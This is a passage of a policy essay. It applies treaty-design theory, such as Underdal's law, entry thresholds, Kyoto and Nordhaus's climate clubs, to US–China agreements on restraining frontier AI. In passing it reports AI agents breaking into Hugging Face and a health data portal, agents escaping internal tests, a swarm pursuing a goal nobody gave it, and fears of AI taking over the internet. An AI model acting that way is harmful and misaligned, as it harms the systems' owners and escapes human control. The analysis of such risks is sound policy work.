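The threshold also discourages free-riding. A keen state would do best to stay out if the other two were sure to keep to 9. But the treaty cannot start without it under this threshold, so staying out leaves it with only 25.5. This gives each keen state a veto, which does no harm because these states want the treaty. A threshold of four would also give a veto to the laggard, which would use it to block the treaty.

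The Kyoto Protocol could enter into force only after at least 55 parties to the UN climate convention had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. No single state could block the first condition. A state could block the second on its own only if its share was above 45%, which would leave the others short of 55%. The United States had the largest share, at 36.1%, so no state had a veto at the outset.

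That changed when President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. The remaining industrialised countries had 63.9% of the emissions, 8.9 percentage points above the threshold. Russia had 17.4%, so the treaty could not take effect without it. When Australia, with 2.1%, also stayed out, the margin fell to 6.8 points, and the treaty then needed Japan too, which had 8.5%.

Russia used its position to win concessions before ratifying the Kyoto Protocol. In 2001, the other governments nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests. In May 2004, the EU agreed terms for Russia's entry into the WTO, and President Putin said this would help speed up ratification. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

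Russia's target required little restraint. It allowed the country to emit as much as in 1990, and emissions had fallen by about a third since then as the economy shrank. The threshold gave a veto to a state that mainly wanted something in return for joining.

A threshold of 40% would have let the protocol take effect without the United States or Russia, but with a smaller share of the world's emissions under control. Drafters can change who holds a formal veto by adjusting the threshold, but that does not change how much the treaty achieves without a given state.

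### Penalties for staying out

In the model, the size of the penalty that would bring in an outsider is easy to work out. If the members hold to a common level *r* whatever the outsider does, and the outsider would do *b* alone, it joins only if staying out costs it at least

(*r* − *b*)²/2

For a laggard with a stake of 1, the penalty needed is 2 if the members' level is 3, 8 if it is 5, and 32 if it is 9. It quadruples each time the gap between the members' level and the laggard's own doubles. Modest penalties can therefore support modest agreements but not ambitious ones.

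The Montreal Protocol is the best-known treaty with a penalty of this kind. Its parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting the chemicals to them in 1993. They also agreed to ban imports of products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party could avoid the bans by showing that it was already complying with the controls.

The protocol's entry threshold reinforced the penalty. To take effect, the protocol needed 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals in 1986. By the time the trade bans began, the members made up most of the market, so an outsider faced losing both customers and suppliers.

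Every state eventually joined, but it is hard to say whether the trade bans or the London promise of money for developing countries mattered more, because the import ban began in the same year as the promise.

Nordhaus modelled a climate club that penalises non-members. Its members keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed minimum and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and tried 44 combinations of four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 per tonne, and 11 tariff rates, from 0 to 10%. For each combination, he looked for a stable club, one that no group of regions would gain by joining or leaving.

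Without a tariff, no region in the model joined the club at any carbon price. When the model started with Kyoto's original members and no penalties, the club always collapsed.

The calculation for the United States shows why tariffs make such a difference. Suppose the carbon price is $25 and the other high-income countries have joined. Without penalties, the United States is better off outside by $8.2 billion a year, mostly because it saves the cost of cutting emissions. With a 4% tariff, it is better off inside by $44.1 billion a year, because it avoids a $15.6 billion loss from tariffs on its exports and gains $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the countries still outside. The gain from its own tariffs would disappear once everyone had joined. But Nordhaus estimates that if the United States were the only region outside, a 2% tariff would cost it about $10 billion a year, a little more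 than it saves by staying out.

At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, tariffs of 2% or more were enough to get every region to join. At $50, tariffs of 5% or more achieved over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff, and at lower rates most regions preferred to pay the tariff. As in the formula above, the cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price, while the cost of the tariff stays the same.

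He also estimates that, with climate damage of $25 per tonne, South Africa, the least enthusiastic region, would prefer a price of $9 but would accept up to $18 rather than have no agreement. China would prefer $14 and the United States $28. Under Underdal's law, a uniform price that needs everyone's consent on its merits could not go above $18, whereas with the tariff every region adopts $25.

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, because the treaty would change trade law to forbid retaliation. He presented the work as an extended example, not a proposal, and warned of the danger to the trading system. His results are therefore more useful for showing how penalties work than for predicting what governments would do.

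Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, dropped that assumption. In their model, members impose the trade taxes that suit them best on outsiders, and outsiders retaliate in the same way, so the penalties are not limited to a few per cent. A core group commits first, and the other countries then decide whether to join. They looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join.

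| Core group | Highest carbon price that brings everyone in | Cut in global emissions |
|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 per tonne | 13.4% |
| EU and United States | $53 per tonne | 18.6% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 per tonne | 28.0% |

The best possible carbon price would cut emissions by 41%. Allowing for retaliation does not break up the club, but this is only a model result, based on trade data from 2014 and the assumption that governments weigh costs and benefits dispassionately.

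### When the outsider is one of two large states

In the model by Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, leaving China out of the core group makes the cut in emissions a third smaller. China still joins a club led by the EU and the United States, but it is among the last to do so, after 13 countries and regions have joined and their combined penalties have become expensive for it. The other members bring China in by reducing what it gains from refusing, but at a carbon price above $53 they cannot reduce that gain enough to keep the club universal.

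In that model, many regions have leverage over China. A bargain that depends on two states may have only a small group with such leverage, or none. Victor's approach is to negotiate among the most important countries, which here are the same two. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's approach is to start with the keenest states, which would leave one state acting alone.

An entry threshold cannot solve this either. Suppose one state has 50% of the world's capacity for some activity, a second has 40% and the rest have 10%. Any threshold above 60% gives each large state a veto. At 55%, only the first has one. At 45%, neither does, and the treaty could start without one of them. It would then limit at most 60% of the world's capacity, and the large state left outside would be free to expand.

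A penalty could still work between two states, but the keener state would gain and the laggard would lose. With stakes of 3 and 1, a penalty of at least 3.5 would get the laggard to accept pledges of 4 each, just as a payment of that size would. If the laggard signs to avoid the penalty, the keener state never has to impose it and gets the full 16. The laggard gets nothing, compared with 3.5 if there had been no deal and no threat. A state that signs on those terms has a strong reason to build up other suppliers and customers until the threat no longer works.

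The threat also has to be believable. Nordhaus's tariffs are believable because, at low rates and without retaliation, they make the country that imposes them richer. A trade war between two large economies usually costs both of them. The United States may also have used up some of its leverage already, because its tariffs on Chinese goods have averaged well above 10%, the highest rate Nordhaus tested, since 2019. The state with more leverage may be the one that wants less restraint. When governments tried to adopt the shipping framework, the United States opposed it and threatened tariffs against its supporters.

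## Which state is more reluctant to restrain frontier AI

Whether the United States or China is more reluctant to restrain frontier AI depends on the kind of restraint. When governments tried to limit shipping emissions, by contrast, the United States was clearly the most reluctant government. Underdal's law works best when applied to one issue at a time, and at least five matter between Washington and Beijing: slowing or pausing development, testing models before release, telling each other about serious incidents, letting companies publish model weights, and keeping humans in control of military decisions. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the company that made it.

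A law already in force is the best evidence of what a government will accept, because the government is already living with its drawbacks. A published official text is weaker evidence, and remarks to reporters are the weakest, since an official can abandon them the next day. Much of the public record of the US–China AI talks consists of such remarks.

| Kind of restraint | United States, by December 2026 | China, by December 2026 | Laggard |
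|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing or pausing development | Trump and the Speaker of the House oppose it | No offer, and no clear refusal | Cannot be told; both may accept almost nothing |
| Testing before release | Voluntary | Mandatory for most public models, mainly for political and social risks | United States on legal duties; unclear on dangerous capabilities |
| Incident notification | Proposed an alert system | Agreed to a channel | Cannot be told until they define an incident |
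| Open release of weights | Encourages it | Companies release strong open models | Probably China, judging by its interests |
| Human control of military decisions | Accepts it in speech | Accepts "human control" in general terms | Cannot be told |

### Slowing or pausing development

President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. He has called AI "almost completely good", though he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that "we have to be careful". On 24 September, the day he received Xi Jinping at the White House, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times, in *'Under human control'* (2026), took this to mean that he would continue to oppose guardrails.

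House Speaker Mike Johnson gave a different reason that month. He said the country could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in June that America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026).

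Whether the United States would accept a matching pledge depends partly on which of these reasons is the real one. Johnson's objection applies to a moratorium that the United States observes and China ignores. It is much weaker against one that both observe, so a government that held only his view might accept a matching pledge it could verify. Trump objects to the rules themselves, so Chinese restraint would not answer his objection.

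Some members of Congress favour restraint. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence. But she is one of 435 representatives, and she complained in the same message that lawmakers had not yet acted. American development may also slow for reasons unrelated to any pledge. In the November midterm elections, voters from both parties showed their opposition to the unchecked growth of data centres, while Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

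China's government has been less blunt. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, had just called for a slowdown, with support from other company leaders, when reporters asked the foreign ministry about the idea in mid-September. The spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that all parties should promote the "open and inclusive development of AI" and that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only get in the way. He did not reject a slowdown or name terms on which China would join one.

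The commentators Qi interviewed for *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, were more hostile. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that companies in the lead want everyone else to slow down "while they keep running". Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the slowdown talk a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge. Neither man speaks for the government, but a state newspaper would probably not have run their comments if Beijing were preparing to accept a slowdown.

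Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, has made the fullest case that China would refuse a slowdown. He wrote shortly before the September summit that the leading American companies are trying to use AI systems to build better ones, which is called recursive self-improvement. Their leaders think this might soon run faster than humans can control. Chinese companies are working on it too, but they have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, so they believe that point is far off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and concentrate on securing supply chains and spreading AI through the economy. Chan asks why they would accept a slowdown "if they don't think a crisis is imminent". If anything, he writes, Chinese companies are trying to move faster to close the gap.

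In terms of the two-state model, Chan argues that China has little stake in slowing down. He infers this mostly from what Chinese leaders and company founders talk about, and they might worry more than they say. He also describes signs of change. Chinese state media covered the July attack in which AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Xi mentioned the risk of "loss of control" that month, and a senior official of China's internet regulator has since warned of "extreme loss of control". Underdal assumed that a government's position can change with its expectations, so China's limit may be rising.

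Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state-linked research institute, frames the problem in terms of graded levels of risk. An agreement based on them could require little now and more once the danger grew. A government that sees no imminent crisis would find such an agreement easier to sign than a pause.

Even if Chan is right, his argument shows only that China would accept little restraint, not that it would accept less than the United States. Trump does not talk as though a crisis were imminent either. Most of the prominent Americans who do are company leaders and researchers, who cannot sign an agreement for the government.

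Neither government seems to have publicly offered to slow development if the other does. The closest thing to an offer came on 20 November, when Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He had resisted earlier, but a spate of technology outages, which led him to replace the White House's cyber director, had given him a domestic reason to change his position. He did not say what the guardrails would cover or when the two countries would negotiate them.

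Unlike President Putin's 2025 offer on New START, Trump's remark included no limits, time period or condition for the other side, and "guardrails" could easily mean the testing and incident alerts that the two sides were already discussing. If neither government would accept any slowdown, no agreement between them can include one, and it makes no difference which is more reluctant.

### Testing before release

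Both governments have enacted comparable rules on testing. In China, most new AI models for public use must be registered with the government and pass a set of tests before release. Chan adds that China requires labels on AI-generated content and limits how humanlike chatbots can be.

In June, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. The order focuses on cybersecurity and rejects mandatory licensing, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026). On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, AP reported. The accord is voluntary, and a company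 would not break the law by ignoring it.

The United States clearly lags China on legal duties, but it is less clear which country is more reluctant to test for the most dangerous capabilities. Chan says that China's current rules generally aim at political and social risks, such as deepfakes of leaders, forbidden statements about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, and chatbots that make people psychologically dependent. A model could pass tests for these risks and still be very good at breaking into computer systems. The American framework has less legal force but more directly addresses the danger that worries both governments' security agencies.

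One system is stricter and the other is more relevant to catastrophic risk, so neither is more ambitious overall. Hovi and Sprinz acknowledged this ranking problem.

China has done some work on extreme risks. The Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, has a framework that requires tests for extreme-risk capabilities before release, but it applies only to the lab's own models. GCSP reports that the framework of TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, has a separate tier for models trained with around 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. But a standard carries less weight than the registration rules. In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft in June that aims to set a similar threshold for the systems it would regulate.

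GCSP takes these developments as evidence that the major powers are converging on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape control. Its article promotes a report that calls for a global compact on those risks, which gives GCSP a reason to emphasise agreement. Governments can also share a fear without being willing to restrain themselves, as the plastics talks showed.

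*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a more careful comparison with a similar weakness. It coded every passage about a risk or a way of governing it in 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents, read in their original languages. It found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on matters such as telling users how a system works. But the coding covers only what the documents contain, and many governments write about risks that they would not sign a treaty to reduce. The study also includes nothing published after April 2024, when the documents were collected.

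The American position has since changed a good deal. President Biden's 2023 executive order called for testing systems before deployment, but the Trump administration rescinded it. In 2025, Vice President JD Vance declared that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that they finished their analysis before Biden's order was withdrawn. If the two governments had agreed on mandatory testing in 2024, the United States might have become the laggard within a year without any change in China.

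Bessent's speech in New York on 10 November gives some idea of what the United States would now accept. He said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the text the Treasury released. Exchanging practices does not require either government to change its own. Such an exchange resembles the sulphur targets in the Oslo protocol, which were close to what countries would have done anyway.

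A shared duty to test would require a bigger change from Washington than from Beijing, since China already has mandatory tests that it could extend, while Trump has rejected compulsory ones. Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, said after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China may be just as unwilling to let foreigners check its results. Its tests serve the Communist Party's control of information, and Beijing's acceptance of them at home is weak evidence that it would accept an American inspector.

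### Telling each other about incidents

The most developed part of the talks is a channel for the two countries to warn each other when an AI system does something dangerous. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States proposed an alert system at talks before the September summit. Stan quotes the official American text, a White House fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which describes a new dialogue on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI, "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The two countries also agreed on a communication channel for incidents, and the next exchange was due by November.

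China's own statement called the new forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters. The different name does little harm, but it shows that each government wrote its own account of the deal. Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

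Specialists interviewed by VOA had different ideas about this. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

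Which side is more reluctant would depend on which incidents the rule covers. A narrow rule about attacks on hospitals would place little burden on either government. A rule that covered every agent that escaped during a company's internal tests would reveal more incidents in the country with the most advanced laboratories. The best-known recent incidents involved American systems, including the Hugging Face attack and, according to Australia, an OpenAI agent's breach of a government health data portal. For now, a broad duty would probably fall mostly on the United States, although Chinese incidents may be less visible.

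Triolo added that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. GCSP says that China's frameworks already require rapid reporting. The US requirements it describes come from the states. California requires reports of critical safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require them within about 72 hours. The United States, which proposed the alert system, may therefore be less able than China to supply it with information.

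Agreement on notification is weak evidence that either state would accept limits on its AI development, because a warning system restricts no training, research or release. Notification could still matter later, because regular reports of dangerous incidents might change how urgent the problem looks to either government, just as scientific evidence persuaded reluctant governments to act on sulphur.

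### Open release of model weights

Neither government has limited the release of model weights as such. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models. Chinese companies have gone further in practice. In the article on the slowdown debate, Qi quotes JPMorgan's finding that open models released in the summer of 2026 by the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai came close to the American frontier. The models are free to download and much cheaper to run.

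A matching pledge offers less protection when it covers open release than when it covers other kinds of restraint. If a rival breaks a pledge to pause training, a state can resume its own training and recover some of what it lost. But if a company in the rival's country publishes the weights of a dangerous model, nobody can recall the copies, and publishing another model in response would only add to the danger.

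According to GCSP, Bessent told CNBC in May that the two countries would agree on a protocol for denying terrorists and similar groups access to the most powerful models. Taken literally, this would require both countries to restrict open release, since a company cannot control who uses a model that anybody can download. China would probably lose more from such a restriction. JPMorgan's analysts wrote that China competes aggressively "on cost, openness and distribution", while the leading American companies mostly sell access to models that they keep on their own computers.

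China is therefore probably the more reluctant state, but the evidence is its companies' strategy, not a refusal by its government. Guo's phrase about "open and inclusive" development is too general to count as a refusal. Beijing also has reasons to want some control. Chinese officials have warned users about security holes in OpenClaw, a popular tool that lets AI agents run tasks on a computer, and a hostile group could use a Chinese open model against Chinese targets. Beijing would give up little by accepting a limit that applied only to models much more capable than the ones Chinese companies now publish.

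### Human control of military decisions

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

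But no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's version, but it does not mention military operations, and Xi had used almost the same words about AI in general at the White House in September.

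The two countries have already agreed, in talks between Xi and President Biden, that AI should not control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version is much broader, covering every major military action, but each of its terms is open to interpretation. For example, "involved" could describe a commander who spends an hour weighing a machine's advice or one who approves a list of targets in ten seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries.

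A promise that a person will make the decision is much harder to check than a promise not to test nuclear weapons, because nobody outside a command post can easily tell whether a person made the decision or merely confirmed it. Neither side has to show anything, so agreeing demanded little of either, and we cannot tell from the agreement which of them would accept less if it came with definitions and checks. The agreement also has little to do with restraining frontier AI. Bessent said it would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy.

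### What a stated position reveals

Underdal's law concerns the most that a government would accept, which may differ from what it says. A state that expects to bargain has a reason to sound more reluctant than it is, so that its rival offers more for its consent. Some of the American talk about refusing all curbs could be such a bargaining tactic, and Trump went from keeping AI "exactly where it is" to "joint guardrails" in less than two months.

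A government can also sound more willing than it is if it expects the other side to refuse. Xi could speak warmly about human control in September without giving anything up, because Trump was resisting guardrails and nobody had asked Xi to limit anything. Critics suspected a similar motive behind China's proposal for a marine reserve. Signing a general declaration also requires a government to give up very little. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control, and both kept building more capable systems.

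Domestic law is harder to fake, so testing gives the clearest answer of the five, though a government may regulate for reasons that would not carry over to a treaty. The other useful evidence is what each side gives up during the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. This restrains Chinese but not American development, which suggests that the American government thinks first of Chinese AI when it wants to limit dangerous AI.

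### Why the leader and the follower refuse

The United States is ahead of China in frontier AI, so a joint pause would affect their competitive positions differently. Suppose the American lead is eight months and China gains one month on it every four months. After two years, the lead would fall to two months without limits but stay at eight if both countries paused. On competitive grounds, the United States should want the pause and China should refuse it, which is roughly Ma's complaint.

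The lead might grow by a month every four months if American companies succeed in using AI to improve AI. Without limits, it would then reach 14 months after two years, so the pause would help China.

If competition were all that mattered and the two governments agreed about which way the gap was moving, one of them would always favour a joint pause. Neither has proposed one, perhaps because they disagree about the gap. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, said at a panel discussion that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, while Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If each government expects to gain ground, each will see a pause as a concession to the other.

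Distrust could also explain the reluctance, since a state that expects its rival to cheat gains nothing from a joint pause. Or one or both governments may want faster AI regardless of what the other does, for economic growth or military power. The first two explanations leave some room for a matching pledge, because better information about the gap and better ways to check compliance could change a government's answer. If the third is right, a government would refuse to slow down even if it were sure its rival would slow down too.

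American officials have sometimes treated the US lead as a reason to talk to China. In May, Bessent said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He said the aim was to put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then roll them out to the world. He was more even-handed six months later in the New York speech. He wanted a relationship built on "balance and reciprocity", but said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

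Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). On the day Trump announced the joint guardrails, he also said "whoever wins SI wins", using his abbreviation for superintelligence. China has little reason to sign an agreement that it believes will keep it in second place, even if it would accept the same limits as an equal. Its reluctance may therefore depend as much on whether an agreement would preserve the US lead as on how much restraint it requires.

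The American position also depends on the country's lead, which could change. A government that refuses to slow down while it is ahead might reconsider if its rival were about to overtake it, and China might lose interest in restraint at the same time. The two states could then swap places as the laggard on restraining development, much as they would in the model if their stakes crossed, even if neither changed its view of how dangerous AI is.

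## What US–China matching would do to frontier AI restraint

The US government has not offered to slow AI development if China does, but some people who build AI systems want such a deal. In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. The blogger thezvi endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and pointed out that it concerned future coordination, not the present pace of development.

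The letter appeared about a week after OpenAI revealed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which everyone would gain if all held back, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do.

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the fullest case for slowing down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown that a swarm of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He wanted companies to continue training models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. His plan has three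 steps: external evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

In a television interview the next day, a reporter asked Dario Amodei whether the United States should slow down if China would not. "This is the toughest dilemma," he replied, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He said he would like a "speed limit on the rate of AI progress" in the long run but did not know if it was possible.

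His essay also sets a condition that differs from matching. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, any slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. Anthropic had likewise argued in May that democracies must lead in AI. This condition allows American restraint to go as far as the American lead permits, even if China does nothing, whereas a matching pledge allows it to go only as far as China's. Which permits more restraint depends on how large the lead is and how quickly it would disappear.

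### Is China pivotal?

Whether American restraint requires Chinese restraint depends largely on how far behind China is. In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimated that China was six to seven months behind the United States in AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American work closely. It calls following this way "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding behind the leader. Drafting includes distillation (training one model on another's outputs), copying techniques that already work, stealing secrets, and buying training data for less than American companies paid a few months earlier.

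The shorter estimate comes mostly from Epoch AI, a research group, which compared the release dates of models and found an average gap of about seven months. The longer one builds on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP started from the fact that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. On past trends, that should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months for each doubling. IFP then used limited evidence, including experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek, to estimate that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

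The two methods agree fairly well, since 13 minus 6.5 is close to Epoch's figure. But Epoch counts only public releases, and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months. ChinaTalk estimates that this delay adds about two months to the real lead, but its headline figure seems to leave them out.

It then considers two ways the United States might slow down alone. The government could limit what companies use to build models, such as computing power or AI systems that do AI research. This would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. By IFP's rule, halving American computing power would remove a little over three of the 13 months. The observed lead of 6.5 months would fall to about five if drafting still closed half of the remaining gap, or to about three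 if it still closed the full 6.5 months.

The other possibility is that companies keep building but wait longer before releasing new models. If they waited six more months, Chinese companies would also have to wait six more months to learn from each model, so the gap might stay the same or even widen. Washington has already pushed companies in this direction. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of a model because of officials' findings. But ChinaTalk acknowledges that delaying a release does not slow the growth of capabilities. A delay would also not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began in a company's own tests.

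ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. Its argument depends on Chinese companies continuing to build on American advances, and that may be changing. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. ChinaTalk doubts that these defences will hold, because resellers give Chinese users access through other countries and a model's actions remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden. If the defences did hold, the American lead would grow, but an American slowdown would no longer slow China much. Amodei wants both a slowdown and stronger measures against distillation, but those measures would weaken one of the ways American restraint now slows China.

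Others think the gap is small, or closing. China Daily, a state newspaper, said that American efforts to block Chinese AI had failed and cited the success of DeepSeek and Kimi K3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. It was describing models that perform well enough at a much lower price, which is different from matching the best American ones. ChinaTalk itself gives a better reason to doubt the size of the gap. Chinese companies are closest to the Americans in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software largely by itself, and this is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research. An average gap of seven months may therefore overstate the American lead in that skill. By contrast, the commentator Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China is too far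 behind for a slowdown to threaten Western dominance.

A lead of a given length can also buy a longer pause than it seems to. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn and must rely on its own research. If *u* is the ratio of learning to own research when the leader stops, then

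time to catch up ÷ original lead = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

If learning provides four-fifths of the follower's progress, *u* is 4 and catching up takes twice as long as the original lead. If it provides half, catching up takes 1.4 times as long. Gan's main example uses a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

In that example, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months and continues safety research, the chance falls to 29%, and if both countries pause for 12 months, it falls to 27%. So the follower's participation hardly matters for the first year. But a leader that paused alone for longer would lose its lead, while a joint pause of 24 months would cut the risk to 7%. Amodei hopes that slowing down would provide "an extra year or two". On these figures, the United States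 could pause alone for the first year but would need China to join for the second.

The percentages are not very reliable because they depend on two assumptions. The first is a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which Gan treats as the upper end of a range. The second is that the first country to finish developing the technology ends the danger from the other. Without the second assumption, the risk is 94% if the leader pauses alone for 12 months and 79% if both countries pause for 24 months.

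A leader that slowed down without stopping could keep its lead for much longer. In the same model, it needs to use only about 0.85% of its computing power for capability research to stay ahead until it finishes. But the chance of catastrophe is still 72%, and most of that risk comes from the follower, which is still racing. China cannot stop the United States from slowing down, but, like the United States under the Kyoto Protocol, it may determine whether doing so helps much.

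### What an equal limit does to the lead

Underdal's law also applies only if governments judge a limit on its own merits. Amodei combined his proposal with measures against China, asking Washington not to sell it powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to preserve American hegemony, as Chen reported in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*. China Daily compared the proposed coordination among American companies to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

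Chip controls could penalize China for staying out of an agreement, but only if joining would lift them. As Amodei presents them, they protect the American lead whether or not China joins. They therefore give Beijing no reason to sign, and they make the slowdown look like part of a plan to hold China back.

Even without chip controls, a joint pause or another rule that treats both countries alike can favour one of them, for example if the United States is six months ahead.

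| Rule for both countries | What happens to the six-month lead | Who loses by it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for a year | It stays at six months | China, if it was catching up |
| Develop at half speed | It becomes 12 months | China |
| Stop at a fixed level of capability | It disappears when China reaches that level | United States |
| Stay below a fixed amount of computing power | It shrinks, if only American companies are near the limit | United States |

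If both countries work at half speed, the difference in capability stays the same, but China needs twice as long to cover it. Amodei's speed limit would have roughly this effect. China might therefore refuse it, however much it feared the technology, and the United States might refuse a fixed ceiling for the same reason. So which country is the laggard depends partly on the kind of equality the negotiators choose, and a pledge to "slow down if China does" doesn't specify which kind.

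How much this matters depends on what a lead is worth. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities the lead is in, how long it would last, and how a small advantage in the best model would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. If a few months' lead is worth little, both governments would lose little by giving it up. Trump's talk of winning the AI race suggests he thinks a lead is worth a great deal.

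### How long a pause could hold

Gan also estimates how long each country would have to respond if the other cheated, and finds that this time shrinks during a pause.

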